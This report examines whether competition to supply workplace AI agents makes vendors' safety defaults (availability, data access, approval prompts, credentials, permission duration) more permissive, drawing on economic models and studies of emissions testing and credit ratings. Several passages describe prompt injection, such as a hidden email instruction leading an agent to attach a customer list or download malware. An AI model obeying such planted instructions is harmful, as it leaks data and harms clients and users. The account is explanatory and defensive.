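# Competition to put AI agents into workplace software, and its effect on their safety defaults

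## Workplace agents, their default settings, and the claim to be tested

A workplace agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in an organisation's messaging, mail, calendar, file or coding tools. It takes a goal, chooses the steps and performs them, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits for the next question. Some of those steps are write actions, which change something, such as sending a message, adding a paragraph to a file or deleting a record. Many agents work inside workplace platforms, the software people already use to communicate and work, such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Copilot Cowork, for instance, sends email, schedules meetings, posts in Teams channels and edits Office documents when asked in plain language (Microsoft, *Get started with Cowork*, 2026).

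Some agents stop for approval before each action, and others run whole workflows unsupervised. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), calls an agent's place on that range "a design choice" and stresses that it matters who makes it. Much of that choice is made through the safety default, the setting that applies unless someone changes it. Safety defaults cover who gets an agent, what it can read and what it may do without asking. A permissive default gives the agent wider availability, access or freedom to act, and a conservative default gives it less. Several large companies now compete to supply the agent that an office uses every day, and that competition may be making their defaults more permissive.

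### One request, step by step

Suppose an account manager types into a channel: "send the client the latest figures."

An employee first needs access to an agent, and vendors set different defaults for this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents are off at launch for Enterprise customers until an administrator (the person who sets software policy for an organisation) turns them on. Slack lets every member with access to its Slackbot agent use it unless an administrator intervenes.

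The agent then reads the channel to work out which client and which figures she means. A data-access setting controls what data it can search. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators choose whether the Gemini assistant may draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. With Drive off, Gemini stops searching Drive by itself, but it still opens any file that a user names.

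The figures are in a spreadsheet in another application, which the agent reaches through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in that application using an account's credentials. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. What the agent can open depends on whose account the connector uses. With the account manager's own login, the agent can open only what she can, but with a shared login it can open anything that login can, no matter who asks. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, about the company's agent for Slack, states that a channel member with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile grants Claude access. Similarly, a temp who cannot open the finance folder could have the agent read from it if the shared login has access.

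The next step is the email. Drafting it harms nobody, but sending it is a write action, although Slack puts both under a single administrator's switch. A vendor can handle sending in three ways. With an approval prompt, a person decides whether to allow that one email. With automated review, software allows or blocks it. In full-access mode, the agent sends it without either check. A builder, the employee who assembles an agent for colleagues, may also be able to set limits in advance, such as letting the agent write only to addresses at the client's domain. Unlike an approval prompt, such a limit works even when nobody is watching.

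After a user approves an action, the software may offer to save her answer. In Microsoft's Cowork, "Always allow" covers similar actions for the rest of the current conversation. Anthropic's Slack agent has a checkbox that saves a member's permission to use her connectors for future tasks in every channel.

### Prompt injection

The agent might pick the wrong client or last quarter's file. Those are ordinary mistakes, and better models make fewer of them. Prompt injection is a different kind of problem, in which an outsider plants instructions in a message, file or web page to get the agent to follow them. If the client's last email contains a hidden instruction to attach the full customer list, the agent may attach it.

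Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed SQL injection by making the database always treat form entries as data. A language model has no such division between data and instructions, so he argues that prompt injection may never go away in the same way. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but he advises assuming that some will work and limiting what a misled agent can do.

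He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule were applied strictly, an agent reading the client's email could do only what the client could, so it could not open the figures. Few workplace agents would be very useful under that rule, so in practice vendors adopt a looser one, and their default settings show how much more they allow.

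The settings also interact. Data access determines how much text from strangers reaches the agent, credentials determine what the agent could give away, and approval determines whether a person sees an email before it is sent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that convinces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. That attack works only if the agent both reads outside mail and can download without a check, so loosening either setting alone may be fairly harmless.

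### Five dimensions, and who controls them

The walk through the request gives five dimensions on which a safety default can be more or less permissive.

| Dimension | Permissive end | Conservative end | Who can usually change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability: who gets the agent | On for everyone | Off until an administrator acts | Administrator |
| Data access: what it can read | Every source the account can open | A few chosen sources | Administrator, builder, sometimes user |
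| Approval of write actions | Full-access mode | A prompt for every action | Builder or user, within the administrator's limits |
| Credentials: whose account it uses | A broad shared account, open to a whole channel | An account with only the access the task needs | Administrator or builder |
| Duration: how long a permission lasts | Until somebody revokes it | One action | User for prompts, administrator for apps |

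Credentials fit the scheme least well because moving from personal to shared accounts can loosen or tighten a default, depending on what each account can access. A finance director's own login, for example, may reach far more than a shared account that an administrator has restricted to one folder. Duration also fits imperfectly, because apps gain new abilities after an administrator has approved them. OpenAI has administrators choose whether actions added later turn on automatically, turn on only if read-only, or stay off.

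The vendor chooses the starting value of every setting and decides which controls customers get. Slack gives administrators control over individual MCP tools only on its top Enterprise plans, and Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* lists small-customer editions that have no administrator console. Customers cannot tighten a setting if their plan lacks the control for it. Below the vendor, administrators set limits for the organisation, builders configure single agents, and users answer any remaining prompts. If a builder chooses "Never ask" for an agent, that setting applies to every colleague who runs it. Vendors can also move a decision from one of these groups to another. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes letting an administrator authorise a connector once for the organisation, so that employees no longer have to authorise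 it individually.

Most of these settings probably stay as shipped. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) examined several hundred people's Microsoft Word settings files and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. That was an informal survey of individuals. A bank's IT department behaves differently because it has staff whose job is to review settings, and Slack makes Enterprise organisations approve every app. A twenty-person firm with no IT staff is closer to the Word user. Like inertia, vendors' advice favours broad access. Google recommends keeping all data sources on for the best performance, and Anthropic writes that the teams who get the most from Claude give it "generous access from the start", although the same post suggests beginning in a few channels and extending access one grant at a time.

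### Who is competing, and for what

The most important platform owners are Microsoft, Google, and Salesforce, which owns Slack. A platform owner controls a workplace platform and decides which agents may run in it. Each of the three also has its own agent on its platform (Cowork, Gemini and Slackbot, respectively). Agent vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic need access to someone else's platform to reach work messages and files. More companies are still entering the market. Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026) covers an open-source Slack rival, built by the payments company Block, that gives agents their own identities and permissions.

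Platform owners want their software to remain the place where work starts. Slack sells Slackbot as "the connective layer for your entire stack", with one conversation replacing a dozen separate assistants. If that works, Slackbot will operate the other applications, and people will have less reason to open them. Platform owners can also earn money from the agents' activity. Microsoft bills Cowork by use, counting model responses, tool calls and browser tasks.

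An agent vendor can gain a similar advantage without owning the workplace platform. Anthropic reports that in its own offices, each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a chat thread, a document and a database query in one answer. An agent with ten connectors is therefore hard to replace, and a later competitor with a slightly better model may not overcome the first vendor's lead. But the vendor still depends on access that others control. Slack lets outside assistants read channels and send messages, but OpenAI warns its customers that heavy use can exhaust a quota that Slack sets, and that a Slack administrator may have to approve the ChatGPT app again before it can take new kinds of action.

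The companies also supply one another. Microsoft's Cowork runs largely on Anthropic's models and also offers one of OpenAI's, though both firms sell agents that compete with it. Anthropic therefore earns something when a customer chooses Microsoft's agent, so the companies are not simply rivals.

### The claim

The claim to be tested is that competition to become the agent a company uses daily leads platform owners and agent vendors to ship more permissive safety defaults than they would with the same models and customers but weaker rivals. Because the claim is about cause, finding that defaults loosened in 2026 would not establish it, and a default that did not change could still be looser than it would have been without competitors. Whether permissive defaults do harm is a separate question.

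People often make a broader version of the argument. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, from March 2026, cites Anthropic's decision to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. That decision concerns company policy on developing and releasing models, so it is little evidence of whether an agent asks before sending an email. The article also reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it refused the Pentagon certain military and surveillance uses, so some customers may reward restraint.

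Competition could also tighten defaults. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 with minimal guardrails, became hugely popular over the following months. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Perplexity responded by marketing its own agent as more secure, and Nvidia released services that it said would make OpenClaw safer to run. These are sales pitches, and a company can advertise security while shipping permissive defaults. Still, they show firms competing on safety as well as on how freely their agents can act, so the claim has to allow for competition that tightens defaults.

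### Four explanations for a looser default

When a vendor does loosen a default, rivalry is one possible reason among at least four.

If rivalry is the cause, a vendor should loosen a default soon after a competitor loosens the same kind of default, without new evidence that the looser setting is safe. It should also give looser defaults to customers who could easily leave than to those who could not. The best evidence would be internal documents that name the competitor, but outsiders seldom see these. Public statements are weaker evidence. Nvidia's chief executive said that "every single company" needs an OpenClaw strategy, which shows that firms felt pressed to have an agent but not how they would configure it.

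If better models or safeguards explain a looser setting, the setting should arrive together with the model or check that justifies it, with published error rates, and should loosen only what the check covers. Anthropic's Slack agent ties one permission to a check in this way. Claude Opus 5 runs the checks on tasks that use a member's personal connectors, and if an organisation turns that model off, Claude declines those tasks. A general appeal to progress is less convincing. Anthropic justifies giving Claude its own accounts partly by the growing length of task that agents can complete reliably, which it says doubles about every four months. That reliability is relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it does not show that an agent resists planted instructions. If David C is right, no model upgrade alone can justify giving free use of powerful tools to an agent that reads strangers' mail.

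Users might also want fewer interruptions whether or not vendors are competing. People took up OpenClaw quickly even though, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, its makers designed it without safety or security guardrails. But its popularity also set off the race that Axios describes, so the episode fits both explanations. Clearer evidence would come from cases where no vendor is competing for the customer, such as the settings companies choose for agents they build for their own staff, or the share of users who turn prompts off in a product that ships with them on. Usage billing also gives vendors a reason to reduce prompts, with or without competitors, because they earn less when a run stalls at an unanswered prompt.

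The last explanation is that approval prompts were not protecting anybody. If people click "Send" without reading, removing the prompt makes the default more permissive but barely changes the risk. In that case, usage logs should show that people approve nearly everything, and people in experiments should miss bad actions that researchers have planted. A vendor that removes prompts for this reason should replace them with another safeguard, such as automated review or a limit on recipients. Careless clicking can explain why there are fewer prompts, but not why an agent is turned on for everyone or reads every mailbox from the first day.

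Timing will often fail to separate the four explanations, because rivals' launches, new models and new safeguards can arrive within weeks of one another. Comparing settings within one company at the same time is more useful. For example, Google turns Workspace's "smart features" off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else. A better model or careless clicking doesn't explain a difference between countries, so local law is the likelier cause.

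## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory offers some arguments that competition loosens safety defaults and others that it tightens them. The arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about whether customers can see the risk of a permissive default and who pays when an agent does harm. Economists developed most of them for other products, such as payment cards, used cars and operating systems, and some fit workplace agents better than others.

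### Platforms, lock-in and shipping early

Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace are two-sided platforms. Each needs employees to use it and software companies to build for it, and each group joins partly because the other is there. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out how a platform divides its charges between two such groups. In their simplest case, with a single platform:

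profit = (buyer's fee + seller's fee − cost per transaction) × share of buyers who join × share of sellers who join

The number of transactions on a platform depends on the share of buyers who join multiplied by the share of sellers who join, so losing a tenth of the sellers means losing a tenth of the transactions even if every buyer stays. A platform may therefore offer one side a low price and make its money on the other. Microsoft earned its Windows profits from users and courted developers by settling its programming interfaces years in advance and spending heavily on support. IBM, whose OS/2 system competed with Windows, tried to profit from developers and charged about $600 for its developer kits. Rochet and Tirole report that observers usually credit Microsoft's choice with helping Windows win, but they present such cases as casual evidence, not as a test.

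A workplace platform can attract agent vendors with loose rules as well as low fees. Agents are more useful when they can read more messages and wait for fewer approvals, so vendors have more reason to build for platforms that allow this. Competition between platforms should therefore loosen the rules for outside agents, though the size of the effect is hard to predict. In later work on the same kind of market, Belleflamme and Peitz find that when sellers start joining several platforms at once, prices to buyers and sellers always move in opposite directions, but either group can end up paying less.

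Platform owners also sell their own agents, which complicates the prediction. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of the economics of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from one platform to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform supplies. A platform's own agent gets deeper integration and can steer users toward the platform's interests, and the platform may also restrict outside agents. So a platform owner might set broad defaults for its own agent and strict ones for everyone else's. In Enterprise organisations, Slack treats Slackbot less strictly than outside apps, which fits that pattern. Slack may also have an innocent reason for this, since it knows more about its own agent than about anyone else's.

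Security features have served commercial ends before. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an essay on the economics of computer security, Ross Anderson reports that some laser printers check whether a toner cartridge is genuine and quietly drop from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch if it came from a competitor. Restrictions that apply only to rivals' agents are therefore poor evidence that a platform owner is cautious.

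Anderson also reports that the present value of a vendor's customer base should equal the customers' total switching costs, meaning what it would cost them to move to a competitor. If leaving an agent would cost a firm $200 per employee in retraining and rebuilt connections, a customer with 1,000 employees is worth about $200,000 to the vendor, which could rationally give up nearly that much to sign it first. An agent's knowledge of its user can also make it hard to leave. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect an agent that has learned about its user over several years to give much better service than a newcomer could. Broad data access would then help a vendor both by improving today's answers and by making the customer harder to win away.

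Because of switching costs, vendors face most of the competitive pressure before customers have settled on an agent. After that, a vendor could either tighten its safety defaults or neglect safety without losing many customers.

Anderson combines lock-in with two other features of software markets: a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the first copy is expensive to make while later copies cost almost nothing. Together these tend to produce one dominant firm, so releasing a product early is worth more than making it secure first. He calls the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational. A company that needs outside developers also has reason to avoid mandatory security, which makes those developers' work harder, and to leave security to users.

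Much of this applies to agents. A vendor can ship an agent that sends email unattended and add finer controls later, leaving administrators and users to limit it. But an approval prompt also leaves work, and perhaps blame, with the user, so a vendor that wants to avoid responsibility might favor prompts. Anderson's account predicts that vendors will push the burden of safety onto customers, but it is less clear whether they would do so through loose settings or constant approval prompts. Defaults are also easier to fix than insecure code because a vendor can change them overnight, although customers whose routines depend on an unattended agent would complain.

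### Risks that buyers cannot see or do not pay for

Safety is hard to sell when customers cannot judge it. George Akerlof made the general argument in 1970, using used cars as his example, and Anderson illustrates it with numbers. Suppose owners have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the owners know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

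An office trying out two agents is in a similar position. It finds out within a day which one interrupts more, but it is much harder to find out how often each would obey an instruction planted in a client's email. Such attacks are rare, so a year without an incident proves little. The buyer therefore notices the interruptions a conservative default causes but hardly sees the protection it provides, so a vendor cannot easily charge more for that default. In the 2025 draft of their survey, Shahidi and colleagues expect that vendors will have trouble explaining to customers when an agent will fail, and that blame will be hard to assign when it does. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) extends Akerlof's argument to agents that hire other agents from public directories, where a small, cheap model can advertise the same skill as a strong one.

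The comparison with used cars is imperfect because vendors publish many of their default settings, which a careful administrator can read, and because the vendor itself may not know how its agent will respond to a new attack. The main thing buyers lack is an estimate of how much risk a given setting carries with a given model.

Even a fully informed buyer may ignore harm that falls on someone else, which economists call an externality. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily spend $100 on software to protect the machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon. If a planted instruction makes an agent leak a client's contract, the client suffers although it neither bought the agent nor chose its settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI companies in general, and adds that a company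 that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Who pays for a security failure can matter more than how much anyone spends to prevent it. Anderson writes that when American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

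A formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes it possible to put numbers on this for agents. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews either, so the harm per action grows with a, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then:

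c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

This is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), if that value is between 0 and 1. When β is 1.5 and the harm h is 0.8 times the review cost c, the best choice is to leave about 8% of actions unreviewed. If the company choosing the setting bears only half the harm, it will act as though h were 0.4 times the review cost and leave 50% of actions unreviewed. If it bears only a quarter, it will review nothing.

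Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. Growing computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an agent do a task, but checking the result still takes human time. It then becomes profitable for each firm to deploy agents without checking their work, even as hidden errors build up for others. They also warn against having AI check AI, because models with similar weaknesses will miss the same mistakes. This is a reason to ask for evidence when a vendor replaces approval prompts with automated review. However, most of their argument would also apply to a firm with no competitors, since it too would save money by not checking.

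### What a vendor without rivals would do

Competition cannot fully explain loose safety defaults if a monopolist would also loosen them. Spence argued in 1975 that prices are a poor guide for a monopolist choosing the quality of its product. The monopolist's sales depend on marginal customers, who are close to not buying, and prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway.

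Suppose 90 firms will buy an agent whatever its default, and ten more will buy only if it stops asking for approval. The vendor gains ten sales by removing the prompts. The 90 might include law firms and clinics that value the prompts highly, but the vendor loses no sales by ignoring them as long as they keep buying. If the undecided customers are instead the ones most nervous about what the agent might do, a monopolist may ship more prompts than most of its customers want.

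Adjustable settings reduce the problem because a law firm, for example, can turn the prompts back on. But they only help customers who change their settings, and most probably don't.

### A toy model with one vendor and with two

The following toy model combines hidden risk, externalities and rivalry. Its numbers are hypothetical and estimate nothing about the real market.

In a simple example, there are 100 possible buyers, and a vendor earns a margin of 10 on each one it serves. The vendor can ship an agent that asks before each write action or one that acts without asking by default. Both versions use the same underlying model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a vendor can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Acting without asking causes expected harm of 4 per buyer. The vendor bears a share s of that harm, for example through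 refunds and legal claims, and customers or outsiders bear the rest. Contracts and liability law largely determine s.

The first case is a monopolist. If its agent asks for approval, it sells to 90 of 100 buyers, because ten find the prompts too tiresome, and it earns 900. If it loosens the default, it sells to all 100 and earns 100 × (10 − 4s), or 1,000 − 400s. Loosening is therefore more profitable if s is below 0.25.

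Now let two vendors share the market. Buyers notice the prompts but not the risk.

| This vendor | Its rival | Buyers this vendor gets | Its profit | Its profit if s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks | Asks | 45 | 450 | 450 |
| Loosens | Asks | 70 | 700 − 280s | 560 |
| Asks | Loosens | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Loosens | Loosens | 50 | 500 − 200s | 400 |

When both vendors ask, each earns 450. A vendor that loosens alone earns more if s is below about 0.89. If its rival has already loosened, a vendor earns 250 by asking and at least 300 by loosening, even if it pays for all the harm. At s = 0.5 the vendors are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both loosen and earn 400 each, although each would have earned 450 if both had kept asking.

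Competition changes the outcome when s is between 0.25 and 0.89. In that range, a monopolist would keep asking by default, but two competing vendors would loosen their defaults. Below 0.25, the monopolist loosens too. Above 0.89, there are two stable outcomes: both vendors keep asking or both loosen, depending on where they start.

Competing vendors loosen their safety defaults more readily than a monopolist because they can take each other's customers. The monopolist gains ten buyers by loosening, whereas a vendor that loosens alone in a two-vendor market gains 25, 20 of them from its rival. Switching costs would shrink that gain. If they limited that vendor to 50 buyers, it would loosen only when s was below 0.25, the same threshold as the monopolist's.

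Now suppose buyers can see the risk, so that a vendor sells to only 40 of them if it is the only one to loosen its defaults. It earns at most 400, less than the 450 it gets by asking. Better information has removed the reason to defect, so mutual caution is now stable at every value of s, including zero, without any change in liability.

It might not get either vendor to go back to asking once both have loosened. That depends on how many buyers the first to go back would attract. Suppose two loose vendors would split the 100 buyers evenly, each earning 500 − 200s. If a vendor that returned to asking also got 50 buyers, it would earn 500, so returning would be more profitable whenever a loose vendor bore any of the harm. If it got only 45, it would earn 450, and both vendors would stay loose at any s below 0.25.

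When buyers can see the risk, competition can even produce safer defaults than monopoly. Suppose a monopolist that loosens its default still sells to 95 buyers who know the risk, because they have no other vendor. It earns 950 − 380s and loosens if s is below about 0.13. Two rivals facing the same well-informed buyers can both keep asking at any s. Whether competition makes defaults safer therefore depends on visibility and liability, not just on the number of vendors.

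Loosening safety defaults may be worth the risk. Suppose an agent that acts without asking causes harm worth 4. If it saves each buyer time worth 6, competition between two vendors to loosen their defaults leaves people better off in total. If the time is worth only 2, it leaves them worse off in total. Everyone gains only when the people harmed also get the time saved, or when someone compensates them. If a supplier's agent leaks a client's contract, for example, the client is harmed but gets none of the time the agent saved the supplier.

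### Models of a safety race

Writers on AI often describe this kind of competition as a race, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race formally. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

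When n teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

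With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and 80% of races end in disaster. If the two teams each learn their own capability, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks.

Several of these assumptions fail for workplace agents:

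- **A single prize.** In the race, the runner-up gets nothing except whatever comfort it takes from the winner's success. A second-placed agent vendor keeps many of its customers and can compete again when contracts come up for renewal.
- **A disaster that wipes out the winner's gains.** An agent that leaks a file usually costs its vendor far less than it earned. Here the market may be more dangerous than the race, since the vendor keeps its profit while someone else bears the harm.
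- **Safety that costs speed.** A conservative default takes little longer to ship than a permissive one. It costs the customer convenience.
- **Simple enmity.** Some agent vendors profit from a rival's sales, as Anthropic does from Microsoft's.
- **No customers.** The information that raises the risk in the race is information about other teams' strength. The information that lowers it in the toy model is what buyers know about safety, so the two results are compatible.

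One prediction that does carry over is that teams take fewer risks when capability counts for much more than risk-taking (a high μ). By analogy, a vendor with a clearly better model has less need of permissive defaults than one whose model is about as good as its rivals'. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related experiment in which participants leaned more toward the unsafe option when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. If vendors behave similarly, those losing ground should loosen their defaults first and the leaders should follow. This is a guess, because the unsafe option in the game gave participants a chance to catch up, and permissive defaults may not do the same for vendors.

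Race models generally leave out much of what matters in a software market. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), they mostly assume that the winner takes everything, and researchers have not yet worked out how users' trust and public scandals change what developers do. The gap matters because the best argument against these models' predictions relies on trust.

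### When rivalry rewards caution

A vendor that expects years of business from a customer risks losing that business if it exposes the customer to harm. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the classic statement of this argument. Buyers pay a price above cost, and the firm keeps earning that margin only while it keeps its promises. The firm loses more by breaking a promise when customers can go elsewhere, so competition strengthens its incentive to protect its reputation.

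In the toy model, buyers must learn quickly for this to work. Suppose a vendor bears none of the harm directly and loosens alone while its rival keeps asking. It earns 700 a year instead of 450 until buyers notice the risk, then permanently drops to 40 buyers and earns 400 a year. Each year's profit counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. If buyers notice after one year, the vendor has gained 250 but loses future profits worth 450, so loosening is unprofitable. If they take two years, it has gained 475 and loses only 405, so loosening is profitable. Rare attacks on agents could easily go unnoticed for that long.

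The reputation argument also depends on vendors earning a profit margin. If competition pushes prices down to cost, a vendor loses little when customers leave, which can weaken its incentive to take care.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a different case for competition that does not rely on buyers choosing the safer product. Tsoy models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms for use in their business. The firms pay for accidents, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, and both they and the supplier can pay for extra safety training. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, a shift from which the industry gains nothing. The supplier may invest too little, because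 it cannot collect from the firms the full value of the safety it provides.

In the same model, however, adding firms reduces each one's profit and therefore its incentive to invest in safety. When there are few firms, adding another can lower total safety investment. The total grows with the number of firms only once there are so many that the supplier, whose training benefits all of them at once, does all the investing. Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and only markets that the new technology does not disrupt.

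Tsoy's result assumes that safety investment never makes the product less useful, which is the most important assumption for agent defaults. Training a model to resist planted instructions costs the vendor money but need not inconvenience the user, so competition may well encourage it. Approval prompts take up the user's time, so the result does not cover them. Competition could therefore give customers both better filters and fewer prompts.

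The effect of competition also depends on how the vendor makes its money. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that competition turns "toxic" when companies profit from acting against their users. More rivals bring more tracking when revenue comes from tracking people to sell advertising, but competition can improve privacy when a company's incentives match its users' interests. Employers pay for workplace agents and suffer some of the damage when one goes wrong, so their interests are closer to the vendor's than a social network user's are to the network's. The employer's clients pay the vendor nothing, so their interests are less aligned with the vendor's.

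Buyers also need to see the risk before they choose, but they may not need much information. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a market in which some AI systems are good and others are lemons. Full disclosure solves Akerlof's problem in this market by letting people choose according to true quality. Ma and Mak (2014) study a product with two qualities that a public agency can verify. They find that price competition leads to the outcome a fully informed planner would choose, even if the agency publishes only a weighted average of the two qualities. A single credible score for an agent might therefore give buyers much of the benefit of a long technical report.

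The credibility of a security test depends heavily on who pays for it. Anderson compares an American scheme, in which the government tested security products that it would rely on, with a European one, in which vendors paid commercial laboratories. The vendors had reason to choose the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, and Anderson did not find the later international version of that scheme satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. An agent vendor that reports its own product's resistance to prompt injection, or hires the tester, gives customers a number to compare, but they can rely on it only if the vendor would also have had to publish a bad result.

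## What studies of other markets show about competition and care

In economic theory, competition can loosen or tighten standards, and economists have measured which happened in several other markets. More competition was associated with more lenient car inspections and, less certainly, with inflated credit ratings. It was associated with faster software patches in one line of research and slower ones in another.

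### Where competition loosened standards

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. It sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't offer a cheaper test but can attract customers by passing their cars. Garages earn far more from repairs and servicing than from tests, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year.

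Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted how many other facilities were within 0.2 miles of each one (1.6 on average), then compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood.

Each extra competitor raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, that is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Over the four years, this comes to at least 39,000 extra passes. The first competitor seems to have about three times the effect of the average one.

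A high pass rate doesn't prove cheating, and the data contain no direct record of a faked test. So Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that cheating to please customers would produce:

- Some facilities test only their own fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes. This also resets several self-checks, which finish only after substantial driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two self-checks unfinished, but newer cars with only one, so they are harder to pass dishonestly. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
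- Facilities in their first year of business responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did.
- Owners of luxury cars switch garages less often than other owners, and competition did not raise their pass rates.

The difference between older and newer cars is the most useful of these results for workplace agents, because the same garages, facing the same rivals, were lenient only where it was easy. Limits that vendors cannot quietly relax may therefore hold up better under competition than limits left to their discretion.

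The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to agents. Garages choose where to open, so the number of neighbours is not random, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot definitively show causation. Fixed prices also left garages with few other ways to compete, whereas agent vendors can cut prices or improve their models. On the other hand, garages that cheated risked losing their licences (the state revoked 66 and suspended 109 in 2010), a risk that vendors do not face when they ship a permissive but legal default.

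Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict between the customer who pays and the people who rely on the result. The borrower usually pays for the grade and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but between 1997 and 2007 a third agency, Fitch, grew from under a tenth of ratings in the median industry to about a third. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to estimate how the two older agencies responded. They measured Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings.

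When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a step, say from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the difference shrank to the equivalent of about one company in nine moving up a step, and was weakly significant. Ratings also became less informative. Companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

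Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. To test this, Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share alone and used the prediction in place of its actual share. The estimated effect was larger, but it varied so much between versions of the test that they advise against relying much on its size.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding. They also measured competition by Fitch's share, but found no relation between that share and ratings after controlling for unobservable differences between industries. Rating inflation is therefore a much less secure result than the emissions one. The loss of predictive power is a separate finding, but it is based on only 186 defaults, and unobservable industry differences could affect it too.

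The effect also seems to depend on the kind of rival. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, apparently because S&P had more reason to worry about its reputation. Investor-paid agencies are not necessarily better at rating, though. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found S&P stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, and Fitch less strict than Egan-Jones. A rival may therefore improve a market without having the better product, if it gives the people at risk something to compare.

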